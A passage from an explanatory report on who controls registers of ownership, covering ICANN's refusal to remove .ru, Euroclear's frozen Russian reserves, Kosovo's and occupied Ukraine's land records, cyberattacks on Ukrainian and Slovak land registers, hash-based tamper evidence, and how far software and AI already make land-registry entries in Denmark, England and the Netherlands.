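ICANN's power is limited because internet providers use its root zone by choice. Henderson pointed out that a government can order the providers in its country to use a different one. She thought that a forced transfer of .ir might lead other countries to abandon ICANN's root zone, and the same name could then lead to different websites in different places. ICANN therefore has a strong reason to stay out of disputes between states, and in 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to remove Russia's .ru.

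Eva can't make a similar threat, since no internet provider will stop using Verisign's list to help one cake shop. If an operator wrongly suspends her name, she can ask Oak for help or go to court, but her website and email will be down while she waits.

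## Whom does the operator of a register obey when governments disagree?

When an American warrant required Verisign to change the entry for bodog.com, no other government had ordered it to leave the entry alone. An operator that receives opposite orders from two governments has to disobey one of them. If operators decide title, they should have the most freedom when two governments' orders conflict, because either choice is lawful somewhere.

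### An order to pay and an order not to

Euroclear, a depository in Brussels, keeps securities accounts for banks, brokers and central banks, much as DTC does. Russia's central bank held part of its reserves there. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, EU sanctions barred Euroclear from carrying out the bank's instructions. Meduza's *Moscow appeals court upholds 18.17-trillion-ruble order against Euroclear* puts these reserves at around €190 billion, and other estimates range from €185 billion to €204 billion.

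In December 2025, while EU leaders were discussing whether to use these assets for Ukraine, the Bank of Russia sued Euroclear in the Moscow Arbitration Court, which hears commercial disputes. The judge heard the case behind closed doors and on 15 May 2026 ordered Euroclear to pay 18.17 trillion roubles (about €200 billion). Higher courts rejected Euroclear's appeals on 16 July and 22 October, according to Vedomosti's *Суд отклонил жалобу Euroclear Bank на взыскание 200 млрд евро убытков* (2026).

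Euroclear called the claim "without merit" and said it did not recognise the Moscow court's jurisdiction. In June it sued the Bank of Russia in a Belgian civil court to block enforcement of the judgment. "Only Belgian courts have jurisdiction that is relevant to us," its spokesman said, as quoted in Landauro's *Euroclear sues Russian central bank over €220 billion damages claim*. The assets were still frozen in late November 2026.

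The spokesman's remark is a legal argument, but it also describes Euroclear's practical position. Euroclear has its headquarters, managers and licence in Belgium. If it paid the Bank of Russia, Belgian authorities could punish the company and its managers. A Moscow judge can order a payment but can't enforce the order in Belgium. An entry therefore normally follows the law of the place where the operator is based.

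On 3 November, the Bank of Russia's lawyers asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff and an IT expert to Euroclear's headquarters to look for evidence that Euroclear had worked with EU institutions on a change to the sanctions rules. According to the Brussels Times article *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents*, the court will hear the arguments in February and March 2027.

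### What the Moscow judgment can reach

A judgment generally has effect abroad only if a foreign court agrees to enforce it, and then only against the losing party's assets in that country. Landauro names China, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan as places where Russia might try to enforce a judgment against Euroclear. Euroclear would be the customer there, since any money or securities it has in those countries are entries kept by a local bank or depository. That institution would obey the local courts for the same reason that Euroclear obeys Belgian ones.

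An EU rule change is meant to block this route. Since 23 July 2026, courts in EU countries have been able to order a claimant to drop proceedings in Russia, or to stop trying to enforce a Russian judgment in "any jurisdiction". Expert's *ЦБ обвинил Евросоюз в изменении законов ради вмешательства в спор с Euroclear* reports that a claimant who disobeys faces a penalty in proportion to the possible damage. A Belgian judge can't stop a court in Kazakhstan from enforcing the Moscow judgment, but could penalise the Bank of Russia for asking it to. The bank sued the Council of the EU over the change on 15 September, arguing that the rule lets European courts interfere with the courts of other states and violates the bank's immunity from enforcement.

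Russia can also act against European companies on its territory. UNN's *Russia demands more than 18 trillion rubles from Europe for frozen assets* reports that President Putin put six Nestlé factories and more than 200 Auchan supermarkets, among other businesses, under "temporary administration". Neither company was a party to the Euroclear case, but their factories and shops are in Russia, as are the officials who keep the company registers.

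### Freezing and confiscation

A freeze stops the Bank of Russia from using the assets in its account but leaves it as the account holder. If the EU lifts the freeze, the Bank of Russia can use the assets again without a transfer. Confiscation would give them to somebody else, and the Bank of Russia would need a new transfer to get them back.

The EU takes money that the assets earn but has so far left the assets themselves alone. In December 2025 it decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead, partly because Belgium feared bearing the cost of Russian retaliation. Euroclear invests the cash that it can't pay out, and Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026) reports that this has earned €3.6 billion so far in 2026. The EU has received €8 billion in all, which it uses to repay lending to Ukraine, according to Fakti.bg's *“Euroclear”: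 Russian assets affect confidence in the EU*.

Stefano Grassi, a European Commission official, told a parliamentary hearing in November 2026 that the Russian assets would stay frozen until Russia ended the war, paid compensation and no longer posed the same threat. Russia says it won't pay (Reuters, *Moscow court rejects Euroclear appeal in frozen assets case, state media reports*), so the freeze, which has no end date, could last as long as a confiscation.

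Russia's central securities depository, the NSD, made a similar argument against the EU's freeze of its assets, but the EU's Court of Justice rejected it on 11 June 2026. Ostrovskis, Cauvin and colleagues (2026), in *Belgium Trends and Developments*, explain that the court regards a freeze as temporary and reversible by nature, however long it lasts. The Bank of Russia has separately challenged the indefinite freeze in a lower EU court.

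The distinction still matters, because a peace settlement could return assets that nobody has confiscated. It is less help to investors who need their money now. Many people who are not under sanctions cannot get at their securities because the NSD holds them in its frozen accounts at Euroclear. The court confirmed that a national authority may release such securities to the customers. But if the authority is slow or sets harsh conditions, the customers have to complain to that country's courts.

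### Ukraine's request to remove .ru

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded, Ukraine's digital minister, Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain endings: .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent .рф, and .su, which dates from the Soviet Union. He also asked ICANN to help cancel the security certificates of websites under those endings and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg.

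ICANN's chief executive, Marby (2022), refused two days later. Neylon (2022), in *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains*, quotes his reasons at length:

- For country endings, ICANN mainly checks requests from authorised parties inside the country. Its policies don't let it disconnect an ending on its own initiative, and it can't act on one country's request about another's internal operations.
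- Doing so would cause "devastating and permanent" damage to trust in the system.
- Other organisations issue the certificates, and independent operators maintain the root servers.
- ICANN's mission does not include imposing sanctions, "regardless of the provocations".

ICANN couldn't cancel the certificates. It could have had Verisign delete .ru from the root zone, but it kept the domain for policy reasons. If .ru had been deleted, browsers outside Russia would have stopped finding .ru websites as the cached answers expired.

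The effect inside Russia would probably have been much smaller. On a mailing list for network operators, an engineer who signs as drc thought it "highly likely" that Russia had its own equivalents of the root servers, because it had been testing how to run its network disconnected. As with Iran's .ir, ICANN also had no control over the list of individual names.

Ukraine could ask ICANN to act but could not force it to. Rubens Kuhl, in a message that Baker (2022) replied to in *Ukraine request yikes*, mentioned an order from a court or government in ICANN's own jurisdiction, the United States, as one exception to its usual practice. No such order came, so the episode is little evidence of what ICANN would do if the US government told it to remove a domain ending.

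### The land records that left Kosovo

A *cadastre* is a register of plots of land, their boundaries and usually their holders. When Serbian forces withdrew from Kosovo in 1999, many of its cadastral records went to Serbia, and others were lost or destroyed. The missing records covered 1983 to 1999. *Cadastral Records*, a page on the talks between Kosovo and Serbia, links their loss to about 60,000 unresolved property disputes. The United Nations, which then administered Kosovo, began rebuilding the cadastre with help from foreign donors.

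Suppose a Serbian family fled its house in Kosovo in 1999 and a buyer now appears as owner in the rebuilt cadastre. The family's best evidence may be an old entry in an archive in Serbia. That entry might prove that the family owned the house, but Serbian officials can't change Kosovo's cadastre or remove the occupier.

In September 2011 negotiators from Serbia and Kosovo agreed on a way to combine the records. Under the *Agreed Conclusions 2 September 2011 Cadastral Records* (2011), Serbia would keep its original records and the EU's representative in Kosovo would receive scanned copies. A technical agency would compare these with the rebuilt cadastre. If they differed, a commission would decide which was correct, and the EU's representative would appoint most of its members. Either side of a dispute could appeal to a panel of Kosovo's Supreme Court, where most of the judges would be international.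 Kosovo's cadastre agency would then change the entry.

The plan gave neither government control over the result, which may be why it failed. Kosovo did not pass the law setting up the technical agency until June 2016, and Serbia's Constitutional Court ruled the agreement unconstitutional. According to the page on the talks, the plan also failed because the old records could call into question many transfers of public property after 1999, and because Serbia feared that officials in Kosovo would decide claims without Serb representatives. A Serbian official quoted in a media digest by UNMIK, the UN mission, said returning the cadastre would not help the Serbs and called Kosovo's own version "based on forgeries".

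By March 2014, Serbia had handed over scanned copies of 12,036 registers of births, marriages and deaths, according to *Civil Registry Books*. People can use a birth record to prove who they are, usually without depriving anyone else of a house.

In October 2026 Kosovo's prime minister, Albin Kurti, said Serbia had not delivered even copies of the land records. Mesazhi's *Kurti* quotes him as saying that the World Bank was helping Kosovo rebuild the cadastre in 115 zones. Serbia's government accused him of accepting only agreements that harm Serbs. Meanwhile, people who buy or build in Kosovo have to deal with its cadastre, so the rebuilt entries gain practical force even if the old ones are more accurate.

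### Homes in occupied Ukraine

Russia has set up a competing land register in the parts of Ukraine that it occupies. Owners with Ukrainian documents had to enter their homes in Russia's property register by 1 July 2026, a deadline that a Russian law of December 2025 brought forward from January 2028.

Human Rights Watch (2026) interviewed 25 Ukrainians and found that officials routinely refused to register anyone without a Russian passport, although the law doesn't explicitly require one. A 74-year-old woman who had fled Mariupol travelled from Germany to Russia to register her flat, but officials rejected her Ukrainian passport. She eventually took a Russian one to keep her home.

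If an owner does not register, the authorities can take the home in several steps:

1. They publish a notice that the home may be "ownerless" and give the owner 30 days to appear in person.
2. If no owner appears and the home isn't in the Russian register, a local commission can declare it ownerless and take over its management.
3. Three months later, the local authority can ask a court to make it the owner.
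4. The authority can then give the home to somebody with a Russian passport, such as a local official or a person on a housing list.

Russia's Civil Code defines ownerless property as property that has no owner, whose owner is unknown, or whose owner has given it up. Courts have nevertheless applied the term to property whose owners they could identify. In October 2025 a court in Mariupol heard that the Ukrainian owner of a flat was too ill to travel, had paid her utility bills and had a relative living there. It still gave the flat to the authorities, because she had not registered it in Russia or renewed the utility contracts. KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group, describes an owner in Berdiansk whose lawyer showed a court the purchase and registration documents and still lost.

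These courts now require people to have an entry in the Russian register to keep their homes, even if they bought them long before that register covered the area. Human Rights Watch found 8,116 court cases about such seizures. The total is probably higher, because it could read only some of the decisions and not every court publishes its cases. In August 2025 Russian officials counted 550,000 properties without documents, which are at risk but have not necessarily been taken. According to UNN, an owner who appears later can claim money only if they are a Russian citizen.

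International law forbids an occupying power to confiscate private property unless military necessity strictly requires it. Ukraine does not recognise the transfers Russia has registered in occupied Mariupol, and does not change its own registers to match. The two countries' registers can therefore list different owners for the same flat. The owner listed by Ukraine may one day recover the flat or receive compensation, but the owner listed by Russia can live in it now.

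### Compelling the operator or replacing it

| Register | Who held the database? | Who held the ground or the servers? | Whose version did others act on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian reserves | Euroclear | Euroclear, in Belgium | Euroclear's, throughout the EU |
| .ru | ICANN and Verisign for the root zone, a Russian registry for the names | Independent operators for the root servers, Russia for the .ru registry | The existing root zone, with .ru still in it |
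| Kosovo's land | Serbia for many old records, Kosovo for the rebuilt cadastre | Kosovo's authorities, for most of the land | Kosovo's, for sales and building there |
| Occupied Ukraine | Ukraine and Russia, each with its own register | Russia | Russia's in the occupied areas, Ukraine's in the rest of the country |

Euroclear could refuse to pay €200 billion because the authorities that could compel it wanted it to refuse. Russia could not compel Ukraine's registrars, so it replaced their register, which it could do because it controlled the homes. Serbia has the old records of Kosovo but can't make anyone there act on them. An operator therefore has a lot of power over title, but that power mostly depends on a government that could force the operator to change an entry or replace it with another.

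Governments can replace a depository too. Hugo Dixon, a commentator, has proposed moving the Russian reserves from Euroclear to another European custodian, with an EU promise to cover losses from the move and from Russian retaliation. The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* reports that he could not say how the EU would pay. If the EU adopted the plan, Euroclear would lose control of the account whether or not it agreed.

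ICANN's refusal is the best evidence that operators have some power of their own, because nobody with authority over ICANN had ordered it either way and it followed its own policy. Euroclear also tries to influence the governments that can compel it. Edwin De Pauw, one of its managing directors, told the European Parliament in November that investors were questioning Europe's commitment to protecting assets, and that scaring them away could make it more expensive for Europe to raise capital. The Bank of Russia alleges that Euroclear went further and got the July rules written for its benefit, but no court has ruled on the claim. Other central banks that share De Pauw's worry can move their reserves to a depository in another country if they do so before anyone freezes them.

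## How can outsiders tell that a record was altered, and restore it?

A court can order an operator to correct a register only if somebody can show what the correct entry is. The best evidence is usually the operator's own database. If an intruder deletes that database or quietly changes an entry, the owner needs evidence from somewhere else. Ukraine and Slovakia faced this risk when attackers disabled their national land registers less than three weeks apart.

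### Ukraine, December 2024

On 19 December 2024 intruders attacked the systems of Ukraine's Ministry of Justice, which runs about 60 databases, including the registers of real estate, companies, births and marriages. Ukraine's security service suspected hackers linked to Russian military intelligence. The pro-Russian group XakNet said it had got in through National Information Systems, the state enterprise that operates the registers. It also claimed to have deleted the main databases and the backups in Poland, according to The Record's *Ukraine’s state registers hit with one of Russia’s largest cyberattacks, officials say* (2024).

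The ministry suspended access to the registers. Without the real estate register, nobody could buy, sell or take a long lease of a property, according to *Ukraine* (2025), a client note from the law firm Baker McKenzie. Gifts of property and mortgages stopped too. Officials recorded births, deaths and marriages on paper, and more than 1,400 couples married in about a week (The Record's *Cyberattack on Ukraine’s state registers disrupts marriage registration, real estate deals*).

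Notaries could still draw up wills and powers of attorney, certify signatures, and issue duplicates of documents in their own files, according to 112.ua's *Registries are not working*. These tasks didn't require looking anything up, but for a sale, a notary has to check that the seller owns the property and whether it is mortgaged.

The ministry restored three notarial registers first and gave notaries five business days to enter what they had done in the meantime. The company register returned on 9 January and the real estate register on 20 January, though notaries could not use the real estate register until a little later.

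The restored data came from "cold" copies, which are kept disconnected from the live system. Glavcom's *Кібератака на реєстри Мін’юсту* cites Dmytro Pakholchenko, an official at the state agency for protecting government data, as the source. The copies were in the National Backup Centre, a protected store separate from the enterprise that ran the registers. If XakNet did delete the copies in Poland, that separation may have saved the registers.

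The justice minister, Olha Stefanishyna, said that no data had been lost (Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact* (2025)). At a later briefing, another official asked who could say that they had lost data. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the records are intact, because few owners read their entry until they want to sell. Baker McKenzie suggested a better test, advising clients to check their entries once access returned and to ask a registrar to use their title documents to restore anything missing or wrong.

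### Slovakia, January 2025

On the morning of 5 January 2025, ransomware struck the Slovak office that keeps the land register. Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The office shut down its systems and the state closed the local land registry departments. The attackers demanded €12 million, which the state did not pay.

After the cyberattack on Slovakia's land registry, nobody outside the office knew at first whether it could recover the register. The agriculture minister, Richard Takáč, promised to restore it from backups and said there was no risk of fraudulent changes to ownership (The Record's *Slovakia’s land registry hit by biggest cyberattack in country’s history, minister says*). But a Slovak news site reported that the office had not made regular automatic backups, according to CIJ News' *Hackers target Slovak Land Registry in major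 cyberattack, data recovery uncertain*, which warned that the state might have to rely on printed records.

After opposition MPs met the heads of the land office and the security authority on 14 January, one of the MPs, Ján Horecký, said that the office had four backups and that the attackers had compromised only one (TASR's *Opposition*, a report by the Slovak news agency). He said that comparing the backups would guarantee working data. The latest backup dated from Friday 3 January and the attack came that Sunday, so few entries were probably missing.

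Comparing copies works well against ransomware, because an encrypted copy is obviously damaged. It works less well against a quiet change. If somebody had altered an entry in October, every copy made since then would contain the same false entry, so comparing those copies would not reveal it. Ukraine's security service thought the attackers there had spent several months preparing, which would have been long enough for a false entry to be copied into the backups.

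The Slovak departments began to reopen on 13 January, and the office put up a website with ownership data as of 3 January. From 28 February the public could see current data, refreshed every 24 hours, but the online application forms still didn't work (TASR's *Land-registry Services with Updated Data to Be Restored on Friday*). In June 2026 the police were still investigating the attack, which reportedly did no permanent damage to the data (TASR's *Polícia naďalej vyšetruje kybernetický útok na kataster*, 2026).

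In Slovakia a buyer acquires land only on registration, so buyers could not become owners while the register was down. The law firm Kinstellar's note *Ransomware attack on Slovakia’s Real Estate Register causes nationwide outage* (2025) argued that this left little room for fraud, since a forger couldn't register anything either. That holds for forged applications, but not for an intruder who can write to the database.

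Existing owners kept their title in both countries. Slovak law presumes that an entry is correct until somebody proves otherwise, and a claim to ownership doesn't expire. An owner whose entry was restored incorrectly could therefore have sued, but would have needed documents to prove the claim.

### Comparing two ledgers

*Reconciliation* means comparing two independently kept records and explaining every difference. It works best where the totals have to match. In the earlier example of shares held through a broker, DTC's books show 60 shares for North, and North's books show 50 for Anna and 10 for Ben. If a clerk at North types 15 for Ben, North's customers appear to own 65 shares, and the next comparison with DTC shows a difference of five.

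If the clerk instead moves five shares from Anna to Ben, the total is still 60, and the comparison doesn't reveal the transfer because DTC has no record of either customer. Reconciliation catches entries that create assets out of nothing, such as Bithumb's 620,000 bitcoins, but misses transfers between customers. It also can't show which of two conflicting records is right, as Synapse's customers discovered.

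A forged sale leaves the number of houses in a land register unchanged, so checking the total would not reveal it. The registry could still compare its list of mortgages with lenders' loan books, or its list of owners with local tax records. Many differences would be innocent, such as a loan the borrower has just repaid, and somebody would have to look into each one.

### Alerts and papers

HM Land Registry's email alerts can stop a forged application, but they miss changes an intruder or dishonest employee makes directly in the database, because no application triggers them. They also fail if the owner has changed email address or doesn't read the message.

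Old contracts, deeds, extracts and notaries' files can show that an entry has no basis. In *Land registry deposits delayed* (2025), the Supreme Audit Office of the Slovak Republic criticised land registry departments for printing out electronic applications, which staff then processed with 12 unconnected systems. The printing wasted time and toner, but it produced copies that ransomware can't encrypt.

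Documents are little help if the forger produced them, and an owner may have only an unverified copy. New South Wales no longer has paper certificates of title, so an owner there would depend on records kept by the registry, the electronic platform and the conveyancer.

### Copies that somebody else holds

A backup is useful only if an attacker who gets into the main system can't also reach the backup. Under an agreement signed in 2017, Estonia keeps copies of its most important databases, including the land register, in a data centre in Luxembourg. Estonia calls this a *data embassy* and, as with an embassy building, Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the centre without its consent.

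If an invader seized Estonia's own data centres, the government would still have its list of who owned each home. As in occupied Ukraine, the list alone wouldn't be enough for owners to return to their homes, but they could use it as evidence in a later claim.

The data embassy doesn't protect Estonians from their own officials, who control both copies. If an official makes a false entry in Tallinn, the next update carries it to Luxembourg. The escrow copies of domain registries have the same weakness, even though an independent company holds them.

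Older copies can reveal such a change, but anyone comparing this month's English register with last month's would have to find it among a huge number of lawful changes.

### Append-only logs and hashes

An *append-only log* is a list whose operator may add rows but may not change or delete existing ones. If Iris sells her plot to Karl, the operator adds a row for the sale and leaves Iris's old row in place. The operator also corrects mistakes by adding rows. Outsiders can use hashes to check that the operator follows this rule.

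A *hash* is a fixed-length number that a program calculates from a piece of data. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash is 32 bytes long whether the data is one name or a whole library. Changing a single letter produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

A *Merkle tree*, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, reduces the hashes of many entries to one:

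1. The operator calculates a hash for each entry.
2. It joins the hashes of entries 1 and 2 and calculates a hash of the result, then does the same for entries 3 and 4, and so on.
3. It pairs up the new hashes in the same way until only one is left, called the *root*.
4. It publishes the root somewhere it can't change later, such as a newspaper.

An example shows how this catches an alteration. It uses three-digit codes in place of real hashes, and the codes for the four entries are invented. The rule for combining two codes is to multiply the left one by 7 and the right one by 3, add the results and keep the last three digits.

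| Entry | Code | Code of the pair | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plot 1: Grace | 417 | 565 (entries 1 and 2) | 290 |
| 2. Plot 2: Henry | 882 | | |
| 3. Plot 3: Iris | 265 | 445 (entries 3 and 4) | |
| 4. Plot 4: Jonas | 530 | | |

For entries 1 and 2, 7 × 417 + 3 × 882 = 5,565, and keeping the last three digits gives 565. The same calculation gives 445 for the other pair. Combining the two results gives 7 × 565 + 3 × 445 = 5,290, so the root is 290. The land office prints the root in Monday's newspaper.

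On Thursday an intruder replaces Iris with Karl in entry 3, and that entry's code becomes 718. The code of its pair changes from 445 to 616, and the root becomes 803. Anyone who has the log and Monday's newspaper can see that somebody has changed an old entry.

Iris can check her own entry without the whole log. She needs only Jonas's code, 530, and the code of the other pair, 565. She combines her own code, 265, with 530 to get 445, then combines 565 with 445 to get 290, and compares that with the code printed in the newspaper.

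Iris therefore needs two hashes to check one entry among four. She would need three for eight entries, and each further doubling adds one. Twenty-four hashes are enough for about 16.8 million entries and 25 for about 33.6 million, so a proof for one of the 27 million titles in England and Wales takes 25. At 32 bytes each, that is 800 bytes, about as much as a paragraph of plain text.

When the office adds four new entries, it calculates one code for them, say 112, and combines it with the old root: 7 × 290 + 3 × 112 = 2,366, so the new root is 366. Anyone who kept the old root can repeat this sum and confirm that the first four entries are still in the log, unchanged.

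With three-digit codes, a forger could try false entries until one gave 290, but that isn't feasible with SHA-256. A dishonest operator could still show Iris one root and everybody else another, so people have to compare the roots they receive. Public logs of websites' security certificates work in much this way, and the owner of a domain name can watch them for certificates that somebody else has obtained for it.

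If the Slovak office had published a root hash on 3 January, anyone with access to the four backups could have checked them against it. But nobody can rebuild a lost entry from its hash, so a register with a hash log still needs backups.

### An unchanged entry can still be false

If a registry accepts an impostor's forged sale, it adds the entry in the ordinary way and includes it in the next root, so every later check succeeds. The Prosecutor General's Office of Ukraine alleges that in 2023 and 2024 a group used fictitious sale contracts to register seven properties to people with no right to them. A hash log would have preserved those entries, as well as the one that made a stranger the owner of the Reverend Hall's house in Luton.

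Iris's row stays in the log after she sells the plot to Karl, so she could still prove that the row is there. A buyer therefore also has to check that no later row concerns the same plot.

Hashes alone would not have stopped Fujitsu's engineers from posting entries in a subpostmaster's name. Each entry would also have needed a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

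### Land titles on a blockchain

A blockchain is also a log protected by hashes, but many computers keep it, so no single office can rewrite it. In the late 2010s several governments tried using blockchains for land records.

The case for storing hashes outside the land office is strongest where owners distrust that office. Georgia's digital register had a poor reputation. Working with Bitfury, a blockchain company, the government began storing hashes of its contents on the Bitcoin blockchain. An official who changed an old entry could no longer hide it from anyone able to compare the register with the stored hashes, because rewriting the hashes would take more than half of the computing power that maintains Bitcoin. Georgia didn't need to change its land law for this, and owners didn't have to look after a secret key.

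The officials whom such a log would restrain usually decide whether to have one. A project in Honduras failed, probably in part because politicians who profited from land grabs did not want a secure register. Countries with honest registries have little to gain from such a log. Sweden's land authority completed a trial sale on a blockchain in 2018, but the project then faded. It was meant to shorten the delay between signing a deed and registering it, which had fallen from as long as four months to about a week.

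Some advocates wanted to go further and make a token on the blockchain the title itself. They would still need a land office, because somebody has to decide who receives the first token for each plot and define rights such as a neighbour's path across a garden. Courts must also be able to move a token against its holder's will, for example after a forged sale, so some authority needs an override like DTC's power to take back tokenised shares. Owners have to trust that authority as they trusted the registry. Land titles also have to last for centuries, whereas Bitcoin has existed only since 2009.

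If one land office runs the blockchain alone, it can rewrite the records, so owners gain nothing from the blockchain. Having several authorities that distrust one another run it together would be a real improvement in a country where no single office is trustworthy. Elsewhere, the office can provide most of the benefit by publishing the register's root hash, for example in a newspaper.

### Who holds the evidence, and who looks at it

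All of these safeguards depend on someone independent of the operator holding the evidence and checking it. A published root is useless if nobody recalculates it, just as Tai Hing's bank statements did not stop its clerk because nobody checked them.

An outsider who finds an altered record also needs a way to make the operator act. Slovakia's audit office found major faults in the land register's computer system in 2019 and referred them to law enforcement, years before hackers attacked the register. After the attack, the land office gave an €8 million order, without a public tender, to the company that had already been providing its services. Galjuš writes in *After Hacker Attack, Land Registry to Be Protected by Same Company* that the new system will take at least two years to build.

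Ukraine's justice ministry ended its cooperation with National Information Systems after the attack and opened a criminal investigation into it, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*. But a year later, when a power cut took the registers offline again, the ministry and the same enterprise restored them (UNN's *Registry operations restored* (2026)). Before reopening the systems, the two checked the integrity of what they had restored themselves.

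## How much of the work do software and AI already do, and how reliably?

Ukraine's justice ministry checked existing entries. In many registers, software now makes entries too, and how much discretion it has matters to owners.

| | Who reads the application? | Who decides? | Where land registries use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based automation | A program, from fixed fields | The program, by checks that people wrote in advance | Denmark, and England for simple changes |
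| A model that suggests entries | An AI model | An employee, who confirms or corrects the suggestion | The Netherlands |
| An AI agent with write access | An AI model | The AI model, which also changes the record | Not in Denmark, England or the Netherlands, as far as their registries disclose |

Verisign's system is rule-based and completes a domain transfer if the old registrar does not respond within five days. DTC's check that a firm is within its limit is also rule-based.

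### Denmark's 200 checks

Denmark has used rule-based software to make entries in its land register since 8 September 2009. The Danish Court of Land Registration, which took over the work of 82 local courts, scanned 75 million sheets of paper and started a system that accepts only digital applications. Within about three years, the system was handling 88% of cases automatically, using some 200 checks, and could register a document in five seconds.

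A program can check a Danish sale because the register and digital signatures both identify people by the personal number each citizen has. If Lise sells her house, the program can compare the number behind her signature with the owner's number in the register. England's register has no equivalent, and HM Land Registry plans only initial design work in 2026/27 on identifying the people in it more clearly. An impostor like the one who sold the house in Luton would pass the Danish check if he had Lise's digital identity, though that is probably harder to get than a forged signature.

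Lawyers at the Danish Court of Land Registration still review some cases. In *Digitalisation of Justice* (2021), the court said that up to 90% of cases were handled automatically and that legal review matters most when a document contains a lot of text or when applicants write or ask for something unexpected. Parliament had considered ending the review of marriage contracts, which the court also registers, but kept it.

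The share of cases handled automatically has hardly moved since. Denmark's land registration court (Tinglysningsretten, 2025) reported between 86% and 89% in every month from January to August 2025, and 87% for the whole of 2024. In 2021 the court expected "robots" to take over part of the legal review and reduce its legal staff. Its statistics don't show whether lawyers now use such tools, but people still handle about one case in eight.

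These percentages cover everything the court registers, including wills. Of the 1.34 million documents it received in those eight months, more than half concerned mortgages and only about 8% concerned ownership. The court could therefore have handled every change of owner by hand and still reported 87%. It probably didn't, but the figure is weak evidence of how often Danish houses change owners without human review.

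Manual review is also quick, averaging one to three days in 2025, so Danish buyers would gain little from automating the rest. In 2021 the court worried more about a system breakdown, because there is no other way to register anything, though it had not had a significant one by then.

### England's simple changes

HM Land Registry automates much less. In October 2022, 29% of applications to change the register went through automatically, according to its *Making our services more efficient* (2022). Legal Futures' *Land Registry “will automate all simple requests” by 2035* more recently reported a million automatic updates a year. That is less than a quarter of the 4.6 million applications the registry processed in 2025–26, so the share may have fallen, or the two figures may count different things.

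The programs complete several simple types of application from start to finish. HM Land Registry's *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025) gives the example of removing a dead owner's name. In 2025–26 the registry added another type, ending a joint tenancy, which stops a co-owner's share from passing automatically to the survivor.

Automating harder applications needs better data from the people who submit them. HM Land Registry (2022) said in a blog post that full automation would require customers to submit applications differently. It has since built checks into the systems conveyancers use, and these return applications with missing or inconsistent details before a caseworker sees them. The registry estimates that this could save customers 300,000 hours of waiting a year by 2028. With these checks, conveyancers prepare more of what ends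 up in the register, a shift Keenan also described in Australia.

In its business plan for 2026/27, HM Land Registry (2026) promises to automate applications for residential mortgages, which it calls the biggest step in automation for many years. These applications suit fixed rules because lenders submit large numbers of similar documents. Mortgages also attract forgers, as in Mrs Rani's case in Ilford. A program that compares a mortgage deed with the register can't tell who signed the deed, and often a caseworker can't either.

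The plan has eight main performance indicators. One is the share of applications completed automatically, and another covers errors in applications that caseworkers complete by hand. None covers errors in automated applications, although the registry also keeps internal indicators. A faulty rule causes an error every time it applies, so a public measure of errors in automated applications would be at least as useful as the one for caseworkers.

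The registry aims to have automated almost all simple requests by 2035. Legal Futures reports that it also wants to automate more complex cases, with experts providing "human quality assurance". That could mean an expert approves each entry or only checks a few afterwards, and owners would have much less protection in the second case.

### A model fills in the form

The Dutch land registry, the Kadaster, already uses AI on the documents that change ownership. A notary sends it a deed, which it files in the public registers. It then copies the details that matter, such as the plot and the parties, into a separate database called the key register. Kadaster's *Act AI*, an entry in the Dutch government's list of algorithms, describes a tool that does much of the copying. (The title is a machine translation. A better one is "Deed AI".)

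The tool combines several small programs. A language model from the University of Groningen finds people's names, and models that the Kadaster trained look for addresses, property descriptions and the type of deed. Pattern-matching rules do some of the rest. An employee always sees the result and corrects it if necessary. The Kadaster rates the risk as minimal and says that legal certainty has probably improved, but the entry's impact assessment field is blank.

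Deed AI has one advantage over a tool that works directly on a register of title. The notary's deed stays on file, so anyone who doubts the key register can read the deed.

Requiring an employee to confirm every suggestion is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because someone who has confirmed hundreds of correct ones may not read the next one closely. At Citigroup, the employee assigned to check the mistaken $81 trillion credit missed the error.

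The Kadaster therefore also checks deeds after processing them. According to *The use of AI in the registration process*, a 2024 presentation by Johannes, one of its managers, it samples 5% of the deeds that people process and 2% of those processed automatically. In 2023, the register was 99.7% correct for most information, above its target of 99.5%. For finding an entry by plot or person, the result was 99.9%, just below the target of 100%.

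Sampling measures how often errors occur, but it corrects only the errors in the sample. If a software fault affects *n* deeds and the Kadaster checks a random 2% of automatic deeds, the chance that the sample misses every faulty deed is 0.98ⁿ, or 82% for 10 deeds. The fault has to affect 35 deeds before the sample is more likely than not to include one, or 14 deeds with a 5% sample. A lower rate for automatic deeds makes sense if the programs handle only easy ones, but rare faults then take longer to find.

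England uses language models on land records that are separate from ownership records. HM Land Registry is copying local land charges, which are restrictions such as planning conditions and tree preservation orders, from hundreds of councils into one register. According to its *Transforming local land charges migrations with AI* (2026), the registry expected the records of Newham, a London borough, to take 20 people three months. With a language model and software that reads scanned text, four people did the work in four weeks. A separate team then cross-checked the data, and every batch passed first time.

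These results come from the registry itself, which compared the tool with an estimate. The tool took more than five years to develop, and handwriting and poor scans remain difficult. Even so, having a team check all the data is a stronger safeguard than checking a 2% sample.

For changes to title, HM Land Registry uses AI mostly to help staff read guidance and documents. An assistant introduced in January 2026 finds answers in the registry's guidance in about half the time an ordinary search takes. Another tool, which the registry described in its previous year's results, automatically compares the documents in an application. The registry is now exploring AI document processing for all its services.

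### Does any AI agent write title?

None of these three registries describes an AI agent that can change an owner's name on its own. Denmark's program follows written rules, the Dutch tool needs an employee's confirmation, and England's language models work on charges and guidance. This covers only what the registries disclose, and they might not announce a small trial.

Some governments want to automate faster. Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates, announced in January 2025 that it would automate all its government processes by 2027 and spend 13 billion dirhams on its digital strategy. An automated process could apply a Danish-style rule or use an agent that weighs evidence, so it isn't clear from the target alone who would decide a disputed sale.

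### Twenty edits later

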